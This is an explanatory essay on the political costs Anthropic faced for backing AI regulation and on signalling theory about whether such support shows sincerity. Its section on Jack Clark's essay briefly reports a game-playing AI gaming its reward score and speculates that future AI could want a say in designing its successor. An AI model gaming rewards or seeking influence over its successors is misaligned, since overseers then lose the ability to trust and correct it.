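# The political costs of backing AI regulation, and whether they make a developer's support credible

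## The companies, officials and laws in the dispute

Anthropic is an American AI company that trains the Claude family of models. It publicly supports binding law on its own industry, meaning statutes with duties and penalties rather than voluntary pledges. In 2025 it lobbied Congress against a ten-year ban on state AI laws and endorsed a California safety bill, SB 53. The Trump administration wanted the ban, and its AI officials objected to California writing rules that would in effect apply nationwide. In October 2025 David Sacks, who then led AI policy at the White House, accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated firms, for instance by burdening smaller rivals. Anthropic denied the accusation.

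### Anthropic and its rivals

Former employees of OpenAI founded Anthropic in 2021. They wanted a company with a narrower focus on AI safety, according to the Semafor report *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill* (Albergotti, 2025). Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a public purpose named in its charter alongside shareholders' returns. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, its chief executive gave that purpose as ensuring that AI benefits everyone (Amodei, 2025). Anthropic is the clearest case of a safety-branded developer, meaning a frontier developer (a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models) that tells the public, its staff and its customers that reducing AI's dangers is one of its main purposes.

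Anthropic is also a large business. Albergotti put its value at $60 billion in May 2025, and Amodei wrote that October that its annualized revenue had grown from $1 billion to $7 billion in nine months. The federal government was among its customers, so the company had something to lose if officials turned against it. In July 2025 the Department of War awarded it a two-year, $200 million agreement to prototype AI for national security. Anthropic also offered Claude across the federal government for $1, and partners such as the software firm Palantir ran the model on classified networks.

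Anthropic's main rivals are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and whose chief executive is Sam Altman; Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory of Google's parent company Alphabet, which Demis Hassabis co-founded; Meta; and Elon Musk's xAI. Microsoft sells AI products and has its own AI division. Several of these companies also publish safety policies. When Scott Wiener, the state senator behind SB 53, presented the bill, a California State Senate press release listed Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had already made voluntary commitments. In 2025 the companies differed visibly in how they dealt with government. Albergotti wrote that most technology chief executives were trying to gain the new administration's favour and influence it from within, while Anthropic fought one of its policies in Congress. That contrast has since faded. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders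 are telling us plainly*, for the news site Axios, that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all called for limits on AI within hours of one another on 30 November 2026.

### The officials

David Sacks is a technology entrepreneur and investor who co-founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017. President Trump appointed him White House AI and crypto czar in December 2024. "Czar" is an informal title for an official who coordinates policy on one subject. Sacks was a special government employee, a temporary status that US rules limit to 130 days of work in any twelve months. On 26 March 2026 he announced that his service in that role had ended. Bose reported for Reuters that he would become co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, an advisory committee of industry and academic experts.

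Sacks still held that seat in December 2026, by VandeHei and Allen's account, so the press is right to call him both a former czar and an adviser to the president. *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* (Constantin, 2026) still gave him the old title in June. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, became czar in October. Clayton also leads the "Super Intelligence Force", a new White House body that coordinates the government's dealings with AI, according to *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* (Duster, 2026). The change matters for judging how much an attack from Sacks can hurt a company, because he ran the policy in October 2025 but could only recommend policy a year later.

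Sriram Krishnan, a former partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, was the White House's senior policy adviser on AI in 2025 and co-wrote the administration's AI Action Plan, its programme for speeding up American AI. In May 2026, Constantin reported, he helped broker an agreement under which Google, Microsoft and xAI give the government early access to their models, with 30 days to assess capabilities and security risks before public release. He left at the end of June 2026, planning to start an outside institution for AI policy. He has since begun raising an AI-focused venture fund of around $500 million, according to three unnamed people cited in The Information's *Ex-Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishnan Targets Raising a $500 Million Venture Fund*.

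Both men came to government from venture capital, where firms own stakes in young companies and have reason to want light rules for them. That interest doesn't prove what motivates the two men. The same is true of Anthropic, which is large enough that it may have an interest in rules a startup would struggle to afford.

### The moratorium on state AI laws

President Biden signed executive orders that, among other things, required companies to tell the federal government when they trained AI models above a certain size. Trump's officials replaced many of these with orders meant to speed up AI development and adoption. Congress had passed little AI legislation, so states passed their own laws. By Albergotti's count, state legislators proposed about 600 AI bills in 2024, and governors signed about 100.

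In 2025 Republicans in Congress added a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation to the One Big Beautiful Bill, which carried much of Trump's domestic agenda. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal law overrides or forbids state laws on the same matter. Its supporters argued that a patchwork of state rules would confuse companies and slow them down in a race with China. Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, attributes that argument to Sacks in particular. Preemption usually replaces state rules with a federal one, but the moratorium did not, and Anthropic objected for that reason. Amodei said that the company preferred one national standard to many state laws, and that he had proposed one himself.

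Albergotti reported on 30 May 2025, citing two people familiar with the matter, that Anthropic was lobbying members of Congress to vote against the bill. Anthropic declined to comment. White House staff working on AI had come to see the company as an obstacle, and at one meeting officials complained about its lobbying. They also objected that Anthropic had hired Elizabeth Kelly and Tarun Chhabra from the Biden administration, and that Ben Buchanan, another Biden official, advised the company and opposed a deal to send advanced AI chips to the Gulf states. The company employed Republican policy staff too. Amodei had also annoyed the officials by predicting that AI would eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. He later described the moratorium as "a single proposed amendment" on which Anthropic had respectfully disagreed. That is accurate about the bill, but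 the White House's irritation had several sources from the start, so it is hard to say how much of the later hostility came from the company's support for regulation.

The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July 2025 by 99 votes to 1. That margin was too wide to credit to one company's lobbying. Amodei noted that many other organizations had opposed the provision, so Anthropic was less isolated than its quarrel with the White House made it look. But Anthropic had taken its position in May, while the administration was still pressing for the measure. Even then, Albergotti thought that preemption faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts, and that Anthropic's opposition might be unnecessary.

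### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

With the moratorium gone, California was free to legislate. In 2024 the legislature had passed SB 1047, also Wiener's bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's briefing, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of SB 53. After the veto, Newsom asked a working group of academics and industry experts for advice. The group recommended a "trust but verify" approach, and Wiener built SB 53 around disclosure. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026 as the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

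Two numbers decide whom the law covers. The law firm Mayer Brown (2025) explains that a "frontier model" is a general-purpose model whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations, and that some of the duties fall only on "large" developers, those with annual gross revenue above $500 million, counting affiliates, in the preceding calendar year. A large developer must:

- write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model's contributing to a mass-casualty incident;
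- publish a transparency report, with a summary of its risk assessments, before it deploys a powerful new model;
- report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, and in some cases within 24 hours;
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models that it uses only internally.

Every frontier developer, large or not, must also allow employees to report dangers to public health or safety. The state Attorney General enforces the law, with civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm ZwillGen. That is a small sum for a company of Anthropic's size, which took in $1 million about every 75 minutes at the revenue Amodei gave in October 2025.

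The framework is the most legally novel part. An analysis from the California Legislature confirms that the state can fine a large developer for failing to comply with its own framework, which makes the company's published promises enforceable. But the developer writes the framework, and a developer that promises less has fewer commitments it can be fined for breaking.

Earlier drafts asked for more. An analysis by the California State Assembly (2025) in September lists what legislators took out or softened, including these changes:

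| Provision | Earlier draft | Amended bill |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Audits | Required | Dropped |
| Risk assessments of internally used models | Disclosed to the public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Contractors | Whistleblower protection | No whistleblower protection |

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September 2025, three weeks before Newsom signed it. Anthropic (2025) praised the bill for relying on disclosure and avoiding the "prescriptive technical mandates" of the previous year's bill. It also praised the confidential summaries of internal risks, a feature of the amended text, so the company was backing the softened version. It said the requirements would formalize what it and many other frontier developers already did. It argued that competition might tempt developers to cut back their safety and disclosure programmes, and that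 a legal duty would hold them all to the same standard.

Anthropic's positions on the law's details bear on how much it had to accept in endorsing it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the $500 million exemption and had supported the exemption to protect startups. Anthropic also wanted the law to go further in places. It warned that a threshold set in computing operations might miss some powerful models, and it asked for more detailed disclosure of developers' tests and for regulators to have the power to update the rules. Supporters and critics still dispute whether a law of this kind nevertheless favours large firms.

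No other major developer joined Anthropic in backing SB 53. KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt* (2025) called it the first large AI company to support the bill, and six weeks later, after the bill had become law, Nolan still described it as the only one. Much of the open opposition came from trade associations. The Assembly's analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opponents, and OODA Loop's *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* adds the Consumer Technology Association (CTA). In August 2025, OpenAI wrote to Newsom arguing that California should treat developers as compliant if they had joined certain federal or European safety arrangements, but its letter did not name SB 53. A developer's silence on a bill is weak evidence of its view, since a trade association can oppose the bill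 on the developer's behalf.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It also requires developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. Like SB 53, it covers only large developers of frontier models. MultiState made this point in *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*, before either bill became law.

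### An older accusation

The accusation of regulatory capture predates all of these bills. In May 2023 Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a federal agency should license the most capable AI models, and critics replied that licensing would protect the companies already large enough to get a licence. That October Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei of trying to capture the regulation of their industry. LeCun also had a stake, since Meta was releasing its models for anyone to download and licensing could have restricted that.

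In 2023, a developer gave up little by asking for regulation, and critics could dismiss the request as talk. By late 2025, Anthropic had angered the officials who set federal AI policy while its rivals were courting them. Does accepting political harm show that a developer means what it says?

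## When a cost makes a statement believable

A developer that suffers for backing a law has shown its sincerity only if an insincere developer would not have taken the risk. Economists have studied this condition since the 1970s, mostly outside politics, such as in hiring. We can use their models to work out which facts about a developer would settle whether it has shown its sincerity.

### What free statements can convey

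Cheap talk is a statement that costs the speaker nothing, so sincere and insincere speakers can both make it. It can still carry some information. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled a sender who knows a fact and a receiver who doesn't but must choose an action that affects them both. In equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behaviour, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which one contains the truth. The closer the two sides' interests are, the more a message can convey. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a correct proof, so the result stands.

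A small example shows why the reports are coarse. Suppose the danger from AI is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 1, and a legislator wants a law exactly as strict as the danger warrants. A developer knows the danger but wants the law stricter by 0.1, perhaps because strict rules would hurt its rivals more. Each side cares only how far the law is from its own ideal. If the legislator believed exact figures, the developer would add 0.1 to each one, so exact figures are useless.

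The developer can still be believed if it uses only two words, "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The legislator then sets the strictness at the middle of the matching interval, which is 0.15 for "low" and 0.65 for "high". A developer that knows the danger is exactly 0.3 would like a strictness of 0.4, which is equally far from both, and at any other level of danger the developer does better with the honest word. But if the developer wanted the law to be stricter than the legislator did by 0.25 or more, even two words would not be credible, and the legislator should ignore whatever it said.

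So a company's warning that AI is dangerous carries some information, but how much depends on how closely the company's interests match the public's. When LeCun accused Altman, Hassabis and Amodei in 2023 of trying to capture regulation, he was in effect saying that their interests differed too much from the public's for their warnings to count as evidence.

### Spence's job market

Employers have a similar problem with job applicants, since every applicant would claim to be productive. In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) asked when education could separate good workers from poor ones even if it taught them nothing useful.

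In his example, workers in Group I are worth 1 to the employer and workers in Group II are worth 2. An amount of education y costs a Group I worker y, in money and effort, but costs a Group II worker only y/2. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount, y*, and 1 to everyone else. Workers get either exactly y* or no education, because any other amount costs more without raising the wage. A Group I worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y* with it, and so stays uneducated if y* is above 1. A Group II worker nets 1 without education and 2 − y*/2 with it, and so gets educated if y* is below 2. When y* is between 1 and 2, only the more productive workers get educated, and the employer's experience with the people it hires confirms its belief that education indicates productivity. An equilibrium like this, in which the two types act differently, is called a separating equilibrium.

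In a pooling equilibrium, both groups act alike. Suppose that half the workers belong to each group and that the employer, expecting a mixture, pays 1.5 to anyone with an education level of 0.4 and 1 to everyone else. Workers in both groups gain by getting the education, so they all get it and the employer can't tell the groups apart. Spence pointed out that such a requirement can persist indefinitely, because no single worker gains by ignoring it.

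The critical assumption is that the signal costs the better type less, but that isn't sufficient for the signal to work. In Spence's example, if education came only in lumps of one unit or three, one unit would not distinguish the better type, Group II, from Group I, and three units would cost Group II more than the higher wage was worth. Developers face a similar problem because they can't choose exactly how much official hostility to incur; they have to choose among the bills that legislators introduce. Spence also noted that if education were too productive relative to its cost, everyone would invest in it and it might stop working as a signal. Similarly, support for a law that is good for business might not distinguish one developer from another, because they would all have reason to support it.

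His model fits AI companies imperfectly. It describes large numbers of job seekers who enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honest signalling. Frontier developers are few and well known, and they deal with the same officials for years, so an insincere one might accept a loss now to be believed later. Employers also find out fairly soon how productive a worker is, whereas officials may never find out whether a company was sincere, so a mistaken belief about it can last a long time.

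### The test for a developer that backs a law

Three quantities decide whether a developer backs a binding law:

- The political cost, c, is what the developer expects to lose by backing it, through hostile officials, rivals, investors or campaigns.
- The private gain, g, is what any developer would gain by backing it, sincere or not: reputation, recruits, customers or weaker rivals.
- The safety value, v, is the extra worth that only a sincere developer places on the law being passed, scaled by how much its support improves the law's chances.

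A sincere developer backs the law if v + g > c. An insincere one does so if g > c. Backing the law therefore separates them only when

g < c < v + g.

Suppose that g is 3 and v is 4, in whatever units the company uses to weigh such things.

| Expected political cost | Sincere developer | Insincere developer | What an observer learns from support |
|---|---|---|---|
| c = 2 | Backs the law | Backs the law | Nothing |
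| c = 5 | Backs the law | Stays out | The developer is sincere |
| c = 9 | Stays out | Stays out | No support to observe |

When c is below g, a company gains more than it loses by backing the law, so a company with no interest in safety would back it too, even though the loss may be real. When c is above v + g, even a company that cares a great deal about safety keeps quiet. Unlike Spence's workers, both types of developer face the same cost but gain different amounts from backing the law. The cost can still separate them, as it does in Spence's model, because v offsets part of it for the sincere developer only.

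The test works only within a range whose width equals v, and v is close to zero if a developer's support makes little difference to whether a law passes. This complicates any reading of Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium. The more certain the moratorium's defeat looked in May 2025, the less even a sincere company stood to achieve by fighting it. Silence on SB 53 is also hard to interpret, because a developer that cared about safety but thought the bill useless would put v at zero and act just as an indifferent one does.

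The value of g also depends partly on what people believe. Suppose again that c is 5 and that backing the law brings any developer 3 in direct benefits. Suppose too that a reputation for sincerity is worth another 3 to a company that everyone believes. If only sincere companies backed the law, everyone would believe the backers, g would rise to 6, and insincere companies would gain by joining them. As they joined, belief would fall and the reputation would lose value. With equal numbers of sincere and insincere companies, the equilibrium is reached when half the insincere ones back the law. Observers then believe a backer with probability two-thirds, the reputation is worth 2, and g is exactly 5, so an insincere company is indifferent between backing the law and not. A cost well above the direct benefits can therefore still fail to fully separate sincere companies from insincere ones if the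 public rewards apparent sincerity enough.

### How far belief should move

Outsiders never know c, g and v exactly, and companies can misjudge them, so outsiders need to estimate how much more likely a sincere developer is to back a law than an insincere one. They can then use Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that a backer is sincere. This equals the share of all developers that are sincere and back the law, divided by the share that back it, whether sincere or not.

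Start with a belief of 0.5 that a given developer is sincere, and suppose that sincere developers back the law with probability 0.9. If insincere developers back it with probability 0.6, because it costs them little, then

0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.6.

Seeing the developer back the law moves belief only from 0.5 to 0.6. Now suppose that the political cost is high enough to cut the insincere figure to 0.1:

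0.5 × 0.9 / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9.

The act and the behaviour of sincere developers are the same in both cases. The cases differ only in the probability that a developer that didn't care would have acted the same way, which is the hardest figure to observe. A supporter and a critic of Anthropic could agree on everything the company did and lost but still disagree about its sincerity, because the supporter puts that probability near 0.1 and the critic puts it near 0.6.

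People's starting beliefs matter too. Someone who starts with a probability of 0.2 would move to about 0.27 in the low-cost case and about 0.69 in the high-cost case, so someone who still has doubts after seeing strong evidence may be reasoning correctly. These probabilities are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

### What a visible loss adds to talk

Companies that back a law usually also explain why they think it necessary, so their audience has to weigh both what they say and what they lose. *Cheap Talk and Burned Money* (Austen-Smith and Banks, 2000) studies this combination by letting the sender in Crawford and Sobel's model use costly messages as well as free ones. Burning money here means destroying something of one's own where the receiver can see it. *Money talks?* (de Haan, Offerman and Sloof, 2011) explains that this waste benefits nobody but can make communication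 precise where talk alone would stay vague. In the legislator example, "high" covers every danger from 0.3 to 1, and the size of an accompanying loss could indicate where in that range the danger lies.

Kartik, in *A Note On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, found an error in Austen-Smith and Banks's main theorem and offered a variant that keeps some of its important implications. He also proved that if cheap talk can't influence the receiver when the sender is unable to burn money, giving the sender that option won't make the talk influential. Applied to AI companies, this means that if officials have good reason to disregard everything a developer says about danger, a visible loss won't make its statements influential, and officials can learn only from the loss itself.

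Unlike burning money, backing a law can also bring private gains, so only the part of the expected cost that exceeds those gains, c − g, resembles money burned. Another difference is that any harm would come from other people, whom the developer's support may provoke, rather than from the developer itself.

### Four kinds of costly signal

By 2023 researchers had begun to apply these ideas to AI companies. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) drew on evolutionary game theory, where a signal's meaning comes from how a community uses it rather than from its literal content. That October the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University, published *Decoding Intentions*, a policy brief by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner on how governments and companies could credibly show what they intend to do with AI. The brief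 sorted costly signals into four kinds.

The classification comes from international relations, where scholars had long recognized two of the four kinds, tied hands and sunk costs. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, derived the other two by asking whether the sender bears a cost now or later, and whether that cost depends on the sender keeping its word. The examples in the table are CSET's.

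| Kind | When the sender pays | Does it depend on keeping one's word? | Example from AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later | Yes: the sender pays only if it backs down | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk costs | At once | No | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment costs | Later | No | Continuing verification of AI systems |
| Reducible costs | At once | Yes: the sender recovers some of the cost by following through | Investment in more interpretable models |

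Quek's examples are military. When the United States builds a nuclear base on an ally's territory to show that it will defend the ally, the construction is a sunk cost and the upkeep is an instalment cost. A government that builds bomb shelters during a crisis incurs a reducible cost, because the shelters will make a war less costly if it fights. Most real signals combine several kinds of cost.

CSET defined costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender pays a political, reputational or monetary price if it backs down. This definition fits tied hands well but is too narrow for sunk and instalment costs, which the sender bears whether or not it backs down. Quek's two questions are therefore the safer guide.

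Quek also tested how people respond to each kind. In December 2017 he gave 1,707 American adults a scenario in which Country X threatens war over a piece of territory. He varied the kind of cost and set its size at 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and then asked how likely X was to carry out the threat. Respondents answered on a scale from 0 to 6, with these average scores:

| Kind of cost | No cost | Low cost | High cost |
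|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 |
| Instalment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 |

For three of the four kinds of cost, a low cost made the threat no more credible than no cost. Quek suggests that a half-hearted signal may reveal a lack of resolve. Only reducible costs raised credibility at both low and high levels. High instalment costs had a weak effect, and the difference from no cost was not statistically significant. These results show what members of the public found convincing in an invented dispute, which may not be what is true. In an earlier experiment, Quek assigned high resolve to some participants, and they were more likely to sink costs. Sinking costs was therefore informative about resolve, but recipients were as likely to give way without the signal as with it.

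### GPT-4, Claude and the quarrel at OpenAI

The third case study in the CSET brief compared OpenAI with Anthropic. In March 2023 OpenAI published a "system card" with GPT-4, describing the model's risks and the company's tests. The brief reported that researchers valued the card, but it judged the card less successful as a broader sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the release of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. OpenAI had meant ChatGPT to be an inconspicuous research preview, but its popularity alarmed competitors, and Google created a fast track for internal product reviews.

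The brief judged Anthropic more favourably. Anthropic had held back its chatbot, Claude, until another company released something similarly capable. The brief classed the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost, and argued that accepting the loss made the company's commitment to safety more credible.

Amodei has since said, in a podcast interview that NDTV reported on in February 2026, that Anthropic had an early version of Claude in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, and held it back to avoid starting a race. Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, by which time competitors led the market. The delay is a good candidate for a costly signal, but its cost is easy to overstate. Even OpenAI did not foresee how popular ChatGPT would be, so Anthropic can hardly have expected to lose as much by waiting as it now seems to have lost. Amodei is also describing his own company's motives years later,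 when the story reflects well on it.

The brief caused trouble because Toner sat on OpenAI's board. Altman reprimanded her for it, according to a New York Times report that Futurism summarized. In an email to colleagues, he called the paper damaging at a time when the Federal Trade Commission, a consumer-protection regulator, was investigating the company. He also wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight". Toner defended it as an academic paper. Senior figures at OpenAI then discussed whether she should leave the board. In November 2023 the board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned within days.

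The paper's role in the dismissal is still disputed. Futurism described the quarrel over it as apparently the main cause. Toner said in May 2024 that the press had overstated the paper's role, and she listed other grievances, including that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. But by her account, as Fortune (2024) reported, the conflict reached a crisis after the paper appeared. In a statement quoted in a second Fortune (2024) article, OpenAI replied that an independent review had found the board's decision was not based on concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

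Altman's complaint is itself an argument from signalling theory. A director who criticizes OpenAI puts her position at risk, so readers can reasonably take her more seriously than outsiders, who criticize the company all the time at no risk to themselves.

### Where support for a law fits

Backing a binding law involves all four kinds of cost, in unequal amounts. The money and staff time that a developer spends on lobbying are sunk costs. Its public endorsement ties its hands, because it would look dishonest if it later fought the law. If the law passes, it constrains the developer further. SB 53, for example, makes a large developer's own safety framework enforceable, although the small fines make this a weak constraint.

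Compliance is an instalment cost, which the developer pays every year the law is in force. Its rivals pay it too, so it may not disadvantage the developer. Preparations such as testing programmes are a reducible cost, because the developer pays for them in advance and they make the law cheaper to obey once it passes. A company that already does what a law requires, as Anthropic said it did with SB 53, gives up little extra by accepting the duties, so most of the evidence that its support is sincere has to come from the political cost of endorsing the law.

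Political cost is mainly an instalment cost, because officials who dislike a company's position can keep causing it problems for years. But the company may be able to end those problems by changing its position. Quek distinguishes instalment costs that a sender can't escape from those it may not bear in full, and argues that the latter need some support from tied hands, meaning a penalty for backing down, to be credible. A developer's staff and customers could provide that support if they would punish it for backing down. Without it, an endorsement is weak evidence of the company's position months later.

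### Expected and realised costs

The c in the inequality is the loss the developer expected when it made its choice, which can be very different from the loss it later suffers. If a company sees a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 50, its expected cost is 5. Its decision is then only as informative as a cost of 5 would make it, whether or not the penalty arrives. A severe punishment from officials therefore proves little about a company's motives if nobody foresaw it.

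An observer estimating the expected cost needs evidence from before the decision: what officials had threatened, how they had treated other companies, and what the developer's executives were writing to one another. Later events help only to the extent that they show what a sensible company would have predicted.

A developer that keeps supporting regulation after officials begin to retaliate is making a new decision, with a better idea of the consequences. Its persistence is therefore stronger evidence of sincerity than its original endorsement. By then, however, retreating would damage its reputation and perhaps drive away staff, so even an insincere company might hold its position.

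### Sincerity, good laws and safe conduct

Even a perfect signal would show only that the developer values the law for the sake of safety. The v in the model is the developer's own estimate, and it may be wrong. A company could accept heavy losses to support a statute that measures the wrong thing or leaves out the most dangerous systems. Sincere support can also have the effects that critics attribute to capture, since a law that burdens small firms does so even if its supporters are sincere. And a law may be worth having even if every company behind it is acting out of self-interest. Legislators have to judge the text on its merits, and a supporter's motives mostly help them decide how far to trust its claims about facts they can't check.

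Concern about danger does not guarantee careful behaviour. According to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026), Anthropic loosened one of its safeguards in late February 2026, so it now has fewer grounds for holding back a model that might cause a catastrophe. The revised policy commits the company to delay as needed, but only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

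Critics can fairly object that a company is asking for binding rules while relaxing one of its own, but the two are compatible under the model. A law also restrains rivals, which is part of why a sincere developer values it. A company that pauses alone bears the whole cost, and a competitor may release a similar AI model anyway. A developer that believed its own warnings might therefore support the law and still refuse to pause alone. A developer that cared only about its market position might do the same if the law cost it little. Neither the company's support for the law nor the change in its policy shows whether its AI models are safe to release, which depends on how it tests them and what it does with the results.

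## The October 2025 accusation and the reactions to it

The public quarrel between Anthropic and the White House began with an essay that didn't mention any bill. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic and led its policy work, first gave it as a talk at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. He published the text in his newsletter on 13 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 53, and Sacks attacked it the next day.

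### Clark's essay

Clark (2025), in *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but Clark argued that people who look closely at today's AI find "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine". He complained that others were spending heavily to persuade the public that AI was just a tool.

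The imagery drew most of the attention, but behind it was Clark's argument that developers grow AI systems more than they design them. They set up the right conditions, add computing power, and then run tests to find out what they have made. Clark, who was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI and later helped to found Anthropic, wrote that he had watched this process yield new abilities for a decade and saw no technical obstacle ahead.

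He was less sure that developers could control the systems' goals. In 2016 he and Amodei, then both at OpenAI, described a program that their team had trained to play a boat-racing game. The program never finished the race because it earned more points by circling through the same high-scoring barrel, even as it hit walls and caught fire. Clark thought that a language model trained to be helpful posed the same problem, because its training also rewards an imperfect measure of what people want. AI had also begun to write parts of the software that developers use to build new models, and he couldn't rule out that some later system would want a say in its successor's design. All this left him "deeply afraid", although he called himself an optimist about making AI work for people.

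His policy requests were mild by comparison. He wanted companies to listen to labour groups, religious leaders and the general public, and he wanted the public to force companies to release information about its concerns, such as job losses, children's safety or AI systems with the wrong goals. But he also said that "a public crisis gives policymakers air cover for more ambitious things", predicted that there would surely be a crisis, and urged that transparency rules be ready before it came. A reader who already suspected Anthropic of trading on fear could see this as a plan, though someone who sincerely expected a crisis might have written the same passage.

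### Sacks's two claims

Sacks replied on X on 14 October that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible" for a "frenzy" of state regulation that was hurting startups (Pietsch, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, Bloomberg, 2025). The first claim is about Anthropic's motives, while the second is about what the company caused and could be true even if its motives were entirely good.

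Sacks didn't explain in the post how the capture was supposed to work. When he renewed the charge in August 2026, Fortune (2026) described it as a claim that Anthropic uses fear to win strict rules that only it can easily obey, which removes startups and open-source models as competitors. In terms of the signalling test, Sacks was saying that Anthropic's private gain from regulation is so large that it would back regulation even if it didn't care about safety. He offered no evidence in the original post of what the company's leaders intended.

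Sacks's claim about state laws is easier to check, and it is weak as he worded it. State legislators were already proposing hundreds of AI bills in 2024, the year before Anthropic endorsed SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator who shares many of Clark's worries, wrote in *AI #138 Part 2* that SB 53 was the only state bill he could remember Anthropic endorsing outright. The company had asked for changes to its predecessor, SB 1047, and then stopped short of endorsing it. Anthropic's lobbying against the moratorium helped keep the states free to legislate, but many others lobbied against it too, and the Senate rejected it nearly unanimously. Anthropic is therefore partly responsible for one state law and for the survival of others, but not principally responsible for all of them.

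Mowshowitz added that Sacks had praised SB 53 only a week earlier as a good candidate for a national framework. Mowshowitz didn't quote Sacks and was openly hostile to him, so the claim may be unreliable. If Mowshowitz was right, Sacks objected more to California passing the law than to what it required.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI risk, answered the charge about motive with a signalling argument. He wrote that nobody would publish something that sounded so unhinged to ordinary readers unless they believed it. The argument has some force, because a cynical head of policy could have asked for transparency rules in a more respectable way. But Clark may have gained respect from some people while losing it from others. He had first given the talk to a sympathetic audience, and Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) noted that Anthropic's regulatory efforts might help it recruit researchers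 who put safety first. 404 Media's *Anthropic Promises Trump Admin Its AI Is Not Woke* observed that many of the industry's critics regard such warnings as self-serving, because they make AI companies seem more valuable and powerful.

### Clark's reply

Clark told Bloomberg that the attack was "perplexing". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, he said that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas and had supported SB 53 only because federal lawmakers had made no progress. He also asked whether Sacks, who said the country needed a federal approach to regulation, had published one, according to eWeek's *White House and Anthropic Clash Over AI Regulation* (2025).

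If the attack genuinely surprised Clark, he didn't knowingly accept it as a consequence of publishing the essay. But he may have said he was surprised to be diplomatic, because White House staff had been complaining about Anthropic since at least May, and a head of policy would have known that.

On X, Clark offered to work with Sacks and argued that light, simple rules would help the whole industry, especially with a threshold to protect small firms. He wrote that Anthropic had learned this from working with startups, and that it served more than 300,000 business customers. He argued that AI should carry labels, as food, medicine and aircraft do. He warned that without such rules the industry might face reactive, restrictive regulation, as nuclear power had.

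Clark's business case, that a mild law now protects AI companies from a harsh one later, was a sensible way to address an investor who worried about startups, but it is less useful as a defence of Anthropic's sincerity. If the argument is right, a developer with no interest in safety also has reason to support the law. The more persuasive the argument is, the less anyone can infer about Anthropic's motives from its endorsement.

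### Krishnan's objection

Krishnan shared a post by Sacks, his colleague at the White House, and made a different complaint. Nolan reported that he described an "AI safety industrial complex" that had lost influence with the change of government and was now trying to "sneak in AI laws for the entire country" through California. He linked it to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and whose donors have funded much of the research on AI safety.

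Krishnan was right about California's reach. Most of the leading American developers have their headquarters there, as Amodei pointed out a week later when he explained why Anthropic had backed the bill. The word "sneak" is harder to justify, because Anthropic had endorsed the bill publicly.

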